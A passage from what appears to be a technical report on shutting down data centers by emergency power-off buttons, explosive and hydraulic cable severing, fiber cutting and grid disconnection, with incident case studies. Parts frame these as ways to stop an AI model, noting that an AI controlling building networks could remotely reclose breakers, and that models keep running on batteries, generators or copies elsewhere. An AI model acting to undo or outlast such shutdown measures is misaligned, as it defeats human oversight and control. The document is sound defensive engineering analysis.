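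Engineers on the mailing list replied to Donelan with unverified stories of their own. In one, a maintenance crew carrying drywall backed into an uncovered EPO button. In another, a computer operator stood between a mainframe and a group of visiting schoolchildren to protect it, leaned back, and accidentally pressed its EPO button. A cover could have prevented both accidents. It wouldn't have helped in a third story, in which a company owner read a smudge on the "emergency power off" sign as a dash, concluded that the button turned off the emergency power, and pressed it on purpose.

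### The OVHcloud fire in Strasbourg

The French cloud company OVH, now OVHcloud, had four working data center buildings on one site in Strasbourg and was building a fifth. Two 20-kilovolt lines supplied the site, with diesel generators and rooms of lead batteries as backup. On March 10, 2021, fire broke out almost simultaneously in a UPS in the SBG2 building and in the batteries connected to it in a separate room.

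The French bureau that investigates industrial accidents, BEA-RI, reconstructed the night of the data center fire in *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:35 a.m. | The fire alarm goes off |
| 12:42 | OVH calls the fire service |
| 12:52 | The fire service alerts the local electricity distributor |
| 12:58 | The order goes out to cut the site's power |
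| 12:59 | The first firefighters arrive and see electric arcs in the power room |
| 1:13 | OVH staff disable the backup supplies for SBG2 |
| 1:27 | The distributor's team arrives |
| 1:28 | OVH staff disable the backup supplies for the other buildings |
| 1:50 | The distributor cuts the grid supply remotely |
| 2:00 | Fire has spread through the whole of SBG2 |
| 2:14 | SBG2 still has current |
| 2:30 | The site becomes electrically safe, by BEA-RI's estimate |

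During the OVH fire, cutting the grid supply took 52 minutes from the order, and making the site safe took 92 minutes. OVH had no site-wide cut-off that was easy to reach in a fire. Before the distributor's team arrived, someone asked the distributor whether it could disconnect the substation feeding SBG2, and it replied that the substation belonged to the customer. When the team arrived, the fire was too close for anyone to work there, so the distributor had to cut the supply at its own substation upstream, which took extra time.

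OVH's staff had to disable the generators before that cut, because they would otherwise have started automatically. The batteries kept supplying current for about 20 minutes after the grid and generators were off, and nobody on site knew precisely how long they would last. Several customers reported that their services kept running well into the night while the building burned, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OVHcloud's data center fire* (2022).

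The local fire service gives a later time than BEA-RI. According to Donelan's summary of its account in *OVH data center fire (2021) report*, the site had no general cut-off, the distributor's staff had difficulty cutting the electricity, and the supply was effectively off only at 3:28 a.m., with current still in the UPS inverters. BEA-RI's time of 1:50 for the grid is more credible because its investigators spoke to the distributor, which operated the switch. The fire service may have recorded when its crews could treat the site as dead, which is the time that matters to firefighters. By either time, the fire had taken the whole building or was about to.

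It is harder to tell how much of the damage the missing cut-off caused. Smoke had reached detectors on every floor within 15 minutes of the alarm. SBG2 had wooden floors and openings that let outside air cool the servers, and OVH had fitted no automatic extinguishing system. The nearest hydrant delivered too little water. BEA-RI lists the slow power cut alongside these factors but doesn't say how much each contributed.

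Firefighters arrived at 12:59 and reported the entire floor above the power rooms on fire at 1:28 or 1:42 (BEA-RI's account gives both times). If somebody had already disconnected the grid, the generators and the batteries, the crew would have had roughly half an hour to attack the fire with water before it spread across that floor. That might have saved the building, though the weak water supply would still have limited them. An automatic extinguishing system could have started even earlier because, according to BEA-RI, it doesn't have to wait for the power to go off and doesn't expose anyone to electrocution.

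The fire destroyed OVH's SBG2 data center and four of the twelve rooms in the building beside it, but nobody was hurt. About 3.6 million websites went offline, and some customers lost their data permanently because their backups were in the same building. OVH expected the fire to cost it about €105 million, according to stock market filings reported by Data Center Dynamics.

BEA-RI recommended that OVH write and practice emergency procedures for making its electrical installation safe. It also concluded that a data center needs a way to disconnect itself from the grid without waiting for an outside company. In its reply to the investigators, OVH (2022) described new procedures for cutting the power quickly and clearer electrical documents for fire crews. It had invited fire services to inspect all its sites within four months of the fire. It also planned to move power and battery rooms into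 separate buildings where it could, and to install automatic extinguishing at every site that lacked it.

OVH was also working on remote cut-offs for separate zones, so that a fire in one area wouldn't force it to disconnect customers elsewhere. Zones also limit the damage if someone presses a cut-off by accident. Data Center Dynamics had heard that operators commonly avoid an obvious cut-off because of that risk.

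### Deliberate cuts during battery fires

The crew in Strasbourg wanted to cut the power but couldn't do so in time. At Pangyo, south of Seoul, the power went off within minutes, and the outage affected people across much of South Korea.

On October 15, 2022, lithium-ion batteries caught fire in the basement of a data center run by the technology company SK C&C, where Kakao, a large internet company, had many of its servers. The science ministry said the fire started at about 3:19 p.m. and services lost power at about 3:22, according to Lim's *Ministry of Science and ICT "Prompt Support for Recovery from Fire Incident"*. The fire department cut power to the building, according to EPRI's *Failure Event*, an entry in a database of battery accidents. After visiting the site, the chair of the responsible parliamentary committee said the power had to be cut because crews needed to use water on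 the fire, and that this shut down the servers on the second floor and above, Asia Economy's *Jeong Cheong-rae* reported.

Kakao would have lost many of its servers even if nobody had deliberately cut the power, because the fire damaged their main cable, which ran across the ceiling directly above the batteries. Asia Economy's *SK C&C Data Center Was Vulnerable to Fire from the Design Stage* attributes the loss of a significant number of servers to that damage, and Kakao's chief executive agreed that it was a major cause. The first loss of power probably came from the fire itself or from automatic protection, since the ministry's times leave only three minutes for a fire crew to arrive, inspect a basement and decide to use water.

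SK C&C said the fire hadn't directly damaged the servers that stored data, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao and Naver Services Disrupted*, but the outage still took down payments, taxi bookings and other services. Most of them required a login from KakaoTalk, a messenger with 43 to 47 million active users in a country of 51 million, according to Data Center Dynamics' *South Korea's government to grill Kakao after data center fire*. Kakao's bank kept working because it used a data center owned by another company. The harm from cutting one building's power therefore depended heavily on how many essential services Kakao ran there without a working backup elsewhere.

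Disruption continued for much of the following week, and the building was still running without backup power when Data Center Dynamics published *Police raid SK Group over Kakao fire outage*. In response, the ministry moved to put all large data centers under a government disaster management system with mandatory safety drills.

The faster power cut in Pangyo may not explain why the servers there survived while those in Strasbourg were destroyed, because the Strasbourg building drew outside air through its floors and the Pangyo fire started in a basement. The Pangyo fire also took around eight hours to put out completely, even with the power off. Disconnecting a battery from the building doesn't remove the energy stored in its cells, and a burning lithium battery can keep heating itself and the batteries around it.

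South Korea had another such fire in September 2025, at a government data center in Daejeon. According to the government's early figures, the fire directly damaged 96 information systems, and staff shut down 551 more as a precaution to protect the equipment after the cooling failed.

### Damage when the power returns

British Airways lost £58 million of business when its data centers failed over a holiday weekend in 2017, Data Center Dynamics reports. Willie Walsh, who headed the airline's parent company, blamed human error. He said at the time that an engineer had disconnected a power supply and that the serious damage came from reconnecting it in an uncontrolled way. The airline and its contractor, CBRE, went to court and later settled privately without either admitting fault. No public investigation has tested Walsh's explanation, so the case is weak evidence about what caused the failure.

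The mechanism he described is plausible. When power returns to a whole hall at once, thousands of power supplies charge their capacitors together while fans and pumps start up. The combined current can be far above the normal load, which can trip breakers again or make the voltage swing. Staff can avoid this by closing the breakers one group at a time and checking each group before closing the next. An unneeded EPO press also forces a restart, which can do more harm than the original cut if staff hurry it.

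### What the outage figures leave out

These cases don't show how often such incidents happen. Data Center Dynamics' *Clearing the smoke when fire strikes* describes a count of press reports that found about 1.5 reported data center fires a year. Of these, 65 percent were real fires, or about one a year. The rest were misreports or incidents in which something else set off the fire suppression system. Downtime across the reports averaged 17.5 hours.

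That count doesn't isolate EPO activations, and it leaves out accidental EPO presses unrelated to a fire and any fire that an operator kept out of the news. In 2010, the Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, surveyed data center managers about the causes of their outages, but the survey doesn't isolate EPO activations either, because it grouped accidental presses with all other human error.

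Judging whether power-off buttons do more harm than good would require knowing how many exist, how often people press them, and how many of those presses were necessary. Operators have little reason to publish this information, and they may agree to keep even the cause of a very public failure private, as in the British Airways settlement.

### When a button is worth its cost

An owner who has to decide without good data can still work out which assumptions would justify a button. The comparison is between a site with an EPO and the same site relying on a slower manual procedure. The button pays for itself when

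*e* × *r* × *L* > *f* × *C* + *m*

On the left, *e* is the yearly chance of an emergency in which cutting power quickly would reduce the damage, *r* is the chance that somebody uses the button and it works, and *L* is the loss the cut would then prevent. On the right, *f* is the yearly chance of an unneeded cut, *C* is its cost, and *m* is the yearly cost of testing and maintenance.

All the inputs below are assumptions. If the world has 10,000 comparable data centers, one reported fire a year means a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 for each site. Many emergencies go unreported, and some involve an electric shock instead of a fire, so the calculation sets *e* ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000. Maintenance costs $10,000 a year. A guard over the button makes accidents rarer, but it also makes it slightly less likely that someone will manage to press the button in a real emergency.

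| | Exposed button | Guarded button |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an unneeded cut (*f*) | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 |
| Chance that it works when needed (*r*) | 80% | 70% |
| Loss it must prevent if an unneeded cut costs $2 million | $62.5 million | $20 million |
| Loss it must prevent if an unneeded cut costs $20 million | about $510 million | about $71 million |

The last two rows give the break-even value of *L*, the loss that the button would have to prevent in each emergency. For the guarded button in the cheaper case, unneeded cuts cost an average of $4,000 a year and maintenance $10,000. Dividing the $14,000 total by 0.001 × 0.7 gives $20 million.

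OVH's expected loss from its fire was €105 million. If euros and dollars are treated as equal, an exposed button at a site facing a similar fire would have to prevent about 60 percent of the loss to break even, while a guarded one would have to prevent only about 19 percent. The half hour that OVH's firefighters might have gained could plausibly have saved a fifth of what burned, but it's much less certain that it would have saved three-fifths. On these figures, whether a button is worth having depends partly on whether it is well guarded.

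The answer also depends heavily on *e*, the least certain input. If emergencies are ten times as common as assumed, every break-even loss in the table falls to a tenth. If they are a tenth as common, even the guarded button has to prevent a $200 million loss. An owner with automatic extinguishing and trained staff at all hours should use a lower *L*, because the fire would do less damage before somebody cut the power by hand.

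An operator that counts only its own losses would ignore most of what happened to subway passengers in New York or to Kakao's users. Counting other people's losses raises the estimated harm from an unneeded cut at a site that runs public services, and from a missing cut-off wherever a fire could destroy other people's data or hurt a firefighter.

The calculation changes again if the emergency is an AI system that its operator can't otherwise stop. With the other figures as in the cheaper case, a guarded button that could prevent a $1 billion loss would pay for itself if the yearly chance of such an emergency were more than about 1 in 50,000. Nobody can measure a chance that small, and the calculation assumes that cutting the power at one site would prevent the loss.

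## Blades, explosive charges and other devices that sever cables

A severing device cuts the conductor itself, so no command can restore power until somebody fits a new part, whereas staff can reclose the breakers that an emergency power-off button opens. Carmakers, electricity companies and fusion laboratories use such devices, which usually cut with a small explosive charge. Most of the engineering in them deals with the moment just after the cut, when a large current can keep flowing across the gap.

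### Why current continues across a gap

When a conductor carrying a large current separates, the last point of contact gets hot enough to vaporize some of the metal. The vapor and the surrounding air ionize, meaning their atoms lose electrons, and begin to conduct. The current continues through this gas as an arc at thousands of degrees, and the equipment beyond the gap still receives power until the arc goes out.

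An equation that the physicist Mayr proposed describes when that happens. He, Wang and Li (2021), in *Application of an Improved Mayr-Type Arc Model in Pyro-Breakers*, give it in this form:

(1/*g*) × d*g*/d*t* = (1/τ) × (*ui*/*P* − 1)

The conductance *g* measures how easily the arc carries current. The voltage across the arc, *u*, times the current, *i*, is the electrical power that heats the arc. *P* is the rate at which the surroundings cool it, and τ is a time constant that sets how fast the arc responds. If the heating exceeds the cooling, *g* rises and the arc keeps burning, but if the cooling is greater, *g* falls and the arc goes out.

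Alternating current passes through zero 100 or 120 times a second, so the next zero is never more than about 10 milliseconds away. At each zero the heating stops, the bracket becomes −1, and the conductance decays exponentially. If the breaker's contacts are far enough apart by then, the breaker only has to keep the arc from reigniting as the voltage returns.

Direct current does not fall to zero on its own, so a DC breaker has to force it down. In the breaker described in *Non-Invasive Parameter Identification of DC Arc Models for MV Circuit Breaker Diagnostics*, the contacts separate inside an air chamber that stretches and cools the arc between them until it goes out. The breaker in *A New Contact Structure and Dielectric Recovery Characteristics* instead discharges a capacitor through the contacts in the opposite direction to the current, which brings the current to zero.

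An 800-volt source delivering 1,000 amperes supplies 8,000 joules in 10 milliseconds (800 × 1,000 × 0.01). If all of that energy went into the arc, it could melt about 13 grams of copper. A person standing beside an open cable would be exposed to the heat, flash and spray of metal.

The circuit also adds the energy stored in the magnetic field that its current creates. This energy is ½*LI*², where *L* is the circuit's inductance and *I* is the current. Twenty meters of cable might have an inductance of about 20 microhenries, which stores only 10 joules at 1,000 amperes. During a short circuit of 16,000 amperes, the same cable stores about 2,600 joules, because the energy rises with the square of the current.

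How much of the source's energy reaches the arc depends on how quickly the arc's voltage rises above the source's. Suppose the arc has a constant voltage *U*, the source has a lower voltage *V*, and the load takes up none of the voltage. The current then falls to zero after a time *LI*/(*U* − *V*), and the arc absorbs

½*LI*² × *U*/(*U* − *V*)

In a circuit with an 800-volt source, a current of 1,000 amperes and an inductance of 20 µH, an arc at 1,000 volts goes out after 0.1 milliseconds and absorbs 50 joules. An arc at 810 volts lasts 2 milliseconds and absorbs about 810 joules. If the arc's voltage stays below 800 volts, the current doesn't reach zero in this simple model, and the source keeps feeding the arc.

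A plain blade that opens a gap of a few centimeters in a DC cable may not stop the current, because an arc can carry it across the gap. The voltage across an arc in open air is very roughly 10 to 20 volts per centimeter, so an 800-volt arc could be around half a meter long. To stop the current, the designer has to move the ends much further apart, cool the arc, split it into several arcs in series, or give the current another path.

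Stopping the current too abruptly produces a voltage spike equal to the circuit's inductance times the rate at which the current changes. With an inductance of 20 µH, stopping 1,000 amperes in 10 microseconds adds 2,000 volts to the circuit, which could destroy electronics in neighboring racks.

### Pyrotechnic disconnectors in electric cars

An electric car's battery can start a fire or electrocute a rescuer if a crash damages the wiring, so many cars have a pyrotechnic disconnector in the main battery circuit. SCHURTER's *APO Pyro Fuse* describes one that the car's control unit or battery management system triggers after a collision or short circuit to disconnect the battery.

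Autoliv (2026), a maker of car safety equipment, says that in its version the charge releases its energy 0.35 milliseconds after the control unit sends a signal. A non-conducting plastic piston hits the busbar (a solid metal conductor) at 0.5 milliseconds. By 0.75 milliseconds the piston has severed the busbar and an arc has formed, and by 1 millisecond the arc is out. The piston cuts only one conductor.

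These devices cut under load, up to limits that their makers state as a voltage, a current and an inductance.

| Product | Largest current it can interrupt | Circuit voltage and inductance | Energy stored in the circuit, ½*LI*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHURTER | 16,000 A | 1,000 V, 20 µH | about 2,600 J |
| HIITIO | 15,000 A | 1,000 V, 15 µH | about 1,700 J |
| HIITIO | 20,000 A | 800 V, 13 µH | 2,600 J |

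The HIITIO ratings come from HIITIO's *Pwer Pyro-Fuse HCSPH 1000V* (2025), and the stored energies are calculated from the makers' figures. Autoliv (2025) directly states an energy limit of 3,500 joules at 1,000 volts. A device that can interrupt 16,000 amperes in a circuit with 20 µH of inductance might fail at the same current with 100 µH, because the circuit would hold five times the energy. The current rating alone is therefore not enough to choose a device for a data center.

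On paper, some of these parts suit an 800-volt rack. SCHURTER's and HIITIO's devices carry up to 400 amperes continuously, enough for a 250 kW rack (about 310 amperes) but not for a megawatt rack (1,250 amperes). HIITIO also requires the customer's cooling system to limit the temperature at the terminals. That could be difficult in a rack, where the device would carry three-quarters of its maximum current day and night for years, as it rarely would in a car.

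Cutting one wire of a two-wire DC circuit stops the current but leaves the other wire connected. In the variant that uses plus and minus 400 volts, the remaining wire can still be at 400 volts relative to earth. Making the rack safe to touch would require a cutting device on each conductor, and the charge stored in the rack would also have to drain.

Autoliv specifies a resistance of more than 50 million ohms across the gap after its 1,000-volt device operates. At full voltage, less than 20 millionths of an ampere would get through, far too little for a person to feel. But the terminal on the battery side stays live, so a technician still has to disconnect the supply before replacing the device.

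### Explosive current limiters in switchgear

Electricity companies use a larger device, the Is-limiter, to protect equipment from short circuits. A conductor thick enough to carry thousands of amperes continuously can't melt quickly in a fault, and a fuse that melts quickly can't carry the normal load, so the Is-limiter connects the two in parallel. In a fault, a small explosive charge ruptures the main conductor, the current moves into the fuse, and the fuse stops it, according to a report by Electricity North West, a network operator in northern England.

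The control unit monitors the size of the current and how fast it is rising, so it can act before the current peaks. The electronics respond in about 15 microseconds, according to slides by the maker, ABB (2019). ABB's *IS-LIMITER* gives less than a millisecond for detection and interruption, while Electricity North West gives a few milliseconds for the entire operation. The longer time may include the time the fuse takes to finish breaking the circuit after the device has limited the current.

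Other products have much higher ratings than the car devices. ABB's *current limiter* lists ratings up to 40.5 kilovolts, a normal current of 5,000 amperes and a breaking capability of 210,000 amperes. These ratings cover both the medium-voltage feeders of a large campus and the low-voltage side of its transformers.

ABB states that the Is-limiter trips only when a short circuit puts the system at risk, and that breakers interrupt smaller short-circuit currents. An emergency stop has to interrupt the normal load, which is smaller still. Firing the charge at normal load would move the current into a fuse designed for much larger currents, which might take far longer to clear it. Anyone wanting to use an Is-limiter as an emergency stop would have to test it at low current first.

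After the device operates, staff replace the spent insert, which holds the conductor, charge and fuse. According to ABB's slides, this work requires no special training, and the factory can refurbish the old insert by replacing those three parts. Repair is quick because the device cuts a part designed to be replaced and leaves the cable intact.

Another report published by Electricity North West says that existing concerns about the device were restricting its use. The device's main benefit is keeping the full fault current from reaching the switchgear downstream, which can therefore be lighter. But if the device fails to fire, that switchgear could be exposed to more current than it can withstand.

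### Pyrobreakers in fusion experiments

Fusion experiments confine hot gas with superconducting magnets, coils that carry very large currents without resistance as long as they stay extremely cold. If part of a coil warms up, it regains its resistance and the current heats it further, which is called a quench. Operators must then remove the current quickly, before the stored energy damages the coil.

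The coils of JT-60SA, a fusion experiment in Japan, store more than 2.3 billion joules, according to Fusion for Energy, the European Union's fusion organization. Thirteen protection units send that energy into resistors. Each unit has a resettable breaker for more than 25,000 amperes and an explosive backup. According to Impiantistica Italiana (2015), an engineering magazine, the explosive breaker is rated for 26,000 amperes and 5,000 volts, like the main breaker, and opens less than a millisecond after the command.

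In the pyrobreaker that He and colleagues describe for a planned Chinese reactor, current flows through the wall of a thin copper cylinder filled with deionized water, which conducts electricity very poorly. To cut the current, an explosive sends a shock through the water, breaking the cylinder along grooves into several rings. An arc forms in each gap between the rings. The arcs are in series, so their voltages add up, and the high-pressure water cools them.

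In a test of a similar breaker for ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, a current of 72,500 amperes left the breaker in 109 microseconds, and the voltage across the breaker peaked at 14,900 volts. The Chinese version took 221 microseconds at 40,000 amperes. Both times are measured from when the current begins to leave the breaker, so they exclude the delay before the explosion reaches the copper.

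To model the arc, He and colleagues used a refinement of Mayr's equation and adjusted its constants until the simulation matched the ITER tests. This gave a cooling power of 2,500 kW and a time constant of 0.02 microseconds. One published set of values for an arc in sulfur hexafluoride, an insulating gas used in high-voltage breakers, is about 16 kW and 0.27 microseconds. The comparison suggests why water works so well, but more than one set of constants can fit the same test, so the values aren't direct measurements of the arc. They did predict a new case well, the Chinese breaker, for which the simulation gave 213 microseconds and a peak of 9,200 volts, compared with 221 microseconds and 9,170 volts in the test.

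The discharge resistor, not the pyrobreaker, absorbs nearly all of the magnet's energy. In the ITER test circuit, the main coil had an inductance of 5 millihenries, so at 72,500 amperes it stored about 13 million joules. The path to the resistor had only a thousandth of that inductance, so the arc needed only on the order of 13,000 joules to push the current into it. A severing device for a data center would have much less energy to divert, because the cables store so little, but it could also divert current into a resistor to limit the voltage surge.

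All of these installations use the explosive as a backup to a resettable device. *Design and Testing of Quench Protection System*, a conference poster about a test bench for ITER's magnets, reports that the main system interrupts 70,000 amperes within 240 milliseconds and succeeded 72 times in a row. Its pyrobreaker, which has its own control unit, interrupted 100,000 amperes within 200 microseconds. *Yinsen* (2026), a design study for a fusion reactor that could power ships, uses the same arrangement for a magnet system that would store 27 billion joules, with a mechanical switch and a solid-state breaker for normal service and a pyrobreaker as a "backup sacrificial interrupter." Although the explosive is faster, engineers use the resettable breaker first because they can test it and use it again.

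### Guillotines in spacecraft and hydraulic cutters for power cables

Spacecraft designers use explosively driven guillotines to cut cables and pipes between parts that have to separate. On the Apollo missions, a guillotine cut the bundle between the command module, which held the crew, and the service module behind it, shortly before the crew re-entered the atmosphere. The blade acts in milliseconds. Separate switches interrupted the power in these circuits first, so the blade cut wires that no longer carried current.

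Repair crews use hydraulic cutters on underground power cables because several similar cables may lie in one trench, and a worker who cuts the wrong one by hand can die. The crew disconnects and tests the cable it means to repair, places the cutter around it, and operates the cutter from a safe distance. A pump forces oil into a cylinder, which closes the jaws over several seconds. The crew expects the cable to be dead, but if it has chosen a live one by mistake, the jaws short the conductors together or to earth, and a breaker upstream disconnects the cable.

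| Device | Published ratings | Operating time | Use under load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car disconnector | Up to 1,000 V DC; 400 A continuous; interrupts up to 20,000 A | About 1 ms | Yes, within its voltage and energy limits |
| Is-limiter | Up to 40.5 kV AC; 5,000 A continuous; interrupts up to 210,000 A | Under 1 ms to a few ms | Yes, for large short circuits |
| Fusion pyrobreaker | 26,000 A at 5,000 V DC; tests up to 100,000 A | 0.1–1 ms | Yes, with a resistor in parallel |
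| Spacecraft guillotine | Depends on the cable's size and material | Milliseconds | Apollo's cut disconnected wires |
| Hydraulic cable cutter | Depends on the cable's size and material | Seconds | No, except to protect a crew that has made a mistake |

All the devices that may be used on a live circuit cut a purpose-built conductor inside a sealed housing. The two that cut ordinary cables need something else to remove the current.

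### When a blade crosses several conductors

A three-phase cable contains at least three conductors with insulation between them. Steel conducts electricity, so a steel blade that cuts through the insulation and touches two phases at once short-circuits them. The current then rises far above the normal load because it bypasses the servers.

The 3 MVA transformer beside a data hall delivers about 4,200 amperes at full load. If its internal impedance is 6 percent, a common value, a short circuit at its terminals would draw about 4,200 ÷ 0.06, or 70,000 amperes. The resistance and inductance of a long cable would reduce that, but the current could still be many times normal. The blade causes the fault, but the nearest upstream breaker stops the current when it detects the fault and opens.

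Sending a signal to the same breaker would get the same result without the short circuit. Breakers are built to interrupt such faults, and some considerably limit the current. ABB's *Powering the AI Revolution* claims that one breaker for the tap-off boxes above the racks keeps the peak current below 17,000 amperes. But every major fault wears the breaker's contacts and strains the conductors. If the nearest breaker fails to open, one further upstream may open instead and cut power to several other racks or pods. If none opens, the blade, the cable and anything nearby burn.

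Even if the breaker works, the blade is useful because reclosing the breaker doesn't restore the supply through a cut cable. Reclosing the breaker may cause another fault if the blade or melted copper still connects the phases.

A designer can avoid the short circuit by routing the conductors separately and giving each its own cutter, or by using a blade that doesn't conduct. An insulating blade may still not prevent it, because arcs from neighboring conductors can join through the hot gas. If the conductors have separate cutters, all of them have to work. In a 415-volt hall, many server power supplies connect between one phase and the neutral wire, so a single uncut phase could keep about a third of them running.

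A metal blade cutting a direct-current cable can connect the positive and negative conductors. Batteries on that circuit then discharge into the short circuit, and opening a breaker on the grid side does not stop them. A breaker or fuse between the batteries and the blade has to interrupt the current.

### Severing devices compared with breakers

| | Severing device | Circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
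| Speed | About 1 ms or less with a charge; seconds with hydraulics | Tens of milliseconds; under 1 ms for some solid-state types |
| Certainty | Can open even if a breaker has jammed, but the trigger or charge can fail | Contacts can weld together and mechanisms can stick |
| Testing | Every full test uses up a device | Staff can operate the same unit thousands of times |
| Remote reclosing | Impossible | Possible if the breaker has a closing motor |
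| Time to restore power | Minutes to hours for a spare insert; hours to days for a cut cable | Seconds once staff have checked the circuit |
| Danger to staff | Explosive or mechanical energy in storage, and an arc if the housing is inadequate | An arc inside a tested enclosure |

Cutting a cable faster with an explosive device helps little in stopping an AI model, because the capacitors in a rack can keep the hardware powered for longer than the time saved. Speed matters in a car or a transformer station because the fault current is still rising and does more damage with each millisecond.

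A better argument for explosive charges is that they are more certain to cut the power. A breaker may fail to open because its grease has hardened over years of sitting closed or because its contacts have welded. A pyrotechnic charge supplies its own energy and forces the conductor apart, whatever the breaker's condition. But the charge can also fail, through moisture, age or a broken trigger wire. It can also fire by accident, so the builders of JT-60SA tested the trigger of their pyrobreaker against electromagnetic interference.

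It takes many tests to establish how reliable a device is. If a type of device works in all of *n* independent tests, a tester can claim with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For the 72 consecutive successes of the ITER test bench, that limit is about 4 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 successes in a row.

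One breaker can perform many of those operations. The test bench's vacuum breaker went through 5,000 mechanical cycles, although cycles without current don't test its ability to put out an arc. Each test of a severing device destroys it, so 3,000 tests require 3,000 devices. Carmakers can spread that cost over large production runs and fire samples from each batch. The owner of a blade built for one data hall can't do either. Passing a small current through the igniter can show that its wires are intact, but only firing the charge shows that the charge works.

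Staff who know what happened can restore power within minutes of an accidental EPO press, but an accidental cut through a busway cable leaves the rack or hall off until electricians splice or replace the cable and then test the insulation. A replaceable link in the circuit, like the one in the Is-limiter, avoids most of that delay if the owner keeps spares on site.

The strongest reason to sever a conductor is that nobody can reconnect it remotely. An intruder or AI system that controls the building's network might close a motorized breaker soon after somebody opens it, but it couldn't replace a severed busbar. However, an owner can get much the same protection from a breaker by leaving out the closing motor, adding a relay that staff must reset by hand, or having staff padlock the breaker open. Many large breakers also slide out of their cabinets, which leaves a visible gap. On a smaller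 scale, a technician can pull out a server tray, which no remote command can then restart.

Someone who still wants an irreversible cut could put a breaker and a severing device in series. The breaker opens first and puts out the arc, and the severing device then cuts a conductor that carries no current, as on Apollo. The severing device still needs the full rating, because it has to cut under load if the breaker fails. It also needs its own trigger, so that one broken wire can't disable both.

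### Cutting fiber

Optical fiber carries light through glass, so cutting it makes no arc and can't cause a short circuit. The glass in a standard fiber is about an eighth of a millimeter thick, and a small blade can cut it with little force. Some cables have steel armor that requires a stronger tool, and a few carry copper wires for power, which need the same care as any other electrical cable.

A fiber-optic link fails almost as soon as it is cut. Light already past the cut takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer to reach the far end. The cutter should leave an opaque blade between the ends or pull them apart, because light can cross a narrow gap between two clean faces that still line up. The remaining hazards are glass splinters and eye injury from invisible infrared light from the end still connected to a transmitter.

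Testing a cutter on network cables costs much less than testing one on power cables. An owner can put the cutter on a patch cord, a short cable that plugs in at both ends, and cheaply replace the cord after each test. A trunk cable is harder to repair because it can hold hundreds of fibers, which technicians have to rejoin with specialized equipment.

Operators can get the same result reversibly, for example by unplugging the cord or cutting power to the equipment that sends light through a fiber-optic cable. SC Magazine UK carried promotional material for hardware that physically disconnects servers, storage or network segments on command. The hardware receives the command over a separate channel and supposedly acts within milliseconds. If it can also reconnect the link remotely, someone who takes over that channel can undo the isolation, which they couldn't do if the cord had been cut.

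Large sites usually have fibers on more than one route, and their routers can move traffic to another route within seconds. Cutting one cable may therefore not disconnect the site, just as a rack with two power feeds keeps running when one is disconnected. Cutting every outside link isolates the site but leaves its computers running. A model inside can still act on whatever it can reach within the building, and copies elsewhere are unaffected.

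### The evidence on blade cutters in data centers

No operator appears to have publicly documented a blade that cuts the power cables of a working data center, whether to respond to a fire or to stop an AI. Operators keep many security measures private, so one could exist without having been disclosed.

The installed device closest to a cable cutter is the Is-limiter, which ABB says is widely used in data centers, though it names no sites and gives no numbers. The device fires an explosive charge automatically when it detects a large short circuit, and isn't a manual emergency stop. ABB offers it to data centers that want Tier 4 availability, the highest level in the Uptime Institute's classification, so its purpose there is to keep them running.

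*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes electromechanically disconnecting a data center's network cables as a last resort if software can no longer contain a dangerous model. The AI kill switches that companies now sell work differently. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs, without disconnecting cables or power.

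## Grid disconnection, backup power and the effect on the grid

An electricity company can cut off a data center without entering the building by opening the breakers on the lines that supply it. At most sites the computers would keep running, first on batteries and then on diesel generators. The grid would still lose the site's whole demand at once, and if the site is large enough, that can disturb the supply to other customers.

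### The first minute and the days after it

Suppose a site's computers draw 100 MW through central UPSs, with diesel generators as backup, and the utility opens its breakers. The times below are typical but vary by site.

| Time after the breakers open | What powers the servers | What the backup equipment does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 milliseconds | The UPS, or capacitors in the racks if there is a brief gap | The UPS detects the loss of voltage and switches to its batteries |
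| 10 milliseconds to a few seconds | UPS batteries | The controls wait to see whether the grid returns |
| A few seconds to about a minute | UPS batteries | The generators start, reach full speed and take over through the transfer switches |
| About a minute onward | Generators, through the UPS | The generators also recharge the batteries |
| Half a day to several days | Generators, until their tanks are empty | Staff refill the tanks if tankers can reach the site |

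Shalin Savalia, who works on data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the facility doesn't drop a single transaction during the change.

Supplying 100 MW from a UPS for five minutes takes 100 × 5/60, or about 8.3 megawatt-hours (MWh). Generators that take over after one minute leave four-fifths of that energy unused. This reserve gives staff some time if an engine fails to start on the first attempt.

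Batteries last longer when the load on them falls. A 2.4 MW pod with enough battery supply for five minutes at full load stores 200 kilowatt-hours. If every server in the pod shut down except one 130 kW rack, that rack's 72 GPUs could run for about an hour and a half, less whatever the UPS itself consumes. Somebody who disables the generators and waits for the batteries to drain therefore can't assume that all the hardware will stop within five minutes.

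Large diesel generators burn very roughly 270 liters of fuel per MWh. Supplying 100 MW takes about 27,000 liters an hour, close to a full road tanker, or about 650,000 liters a day, not counting the fuel needed to power cooling. The Uptime Institute's tier standard calls for at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep more. If only the utility's breaker were opened, the servers might run for a day or two, or indefinitely if fuel deliveries continued.

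The amount of equipment that must be disconnected depends on the type of UPS. *Incident Review*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, puts central UPSs at 2 to 5 MW each and rack-mounted ones at 3 to 4 kW. A 100 MW site would need 20 to 50 central UPSs or at least 25,000 rack-mounted ones. A third design, the diesel rotary UPS, uses a flywheel instead of batteries. The flywheel stores much less energy than batteries do, but it keeps a generator turning until a clutch connects a diesel engine, which then drives the generator.

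In the first minute after grid power is lost, pumps and chillers without a UPS stop until the generators start, while the servers keep producing heat. If the generators then supplied the servers but not the cooling, the servers would overheat and their built-in protection would eventually shut them down, but the timing would be unreliable.

GPUs without any backup supply, like those at Microsoft's Atlanta site, would stop almost at once.

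### Sites that generate their own power

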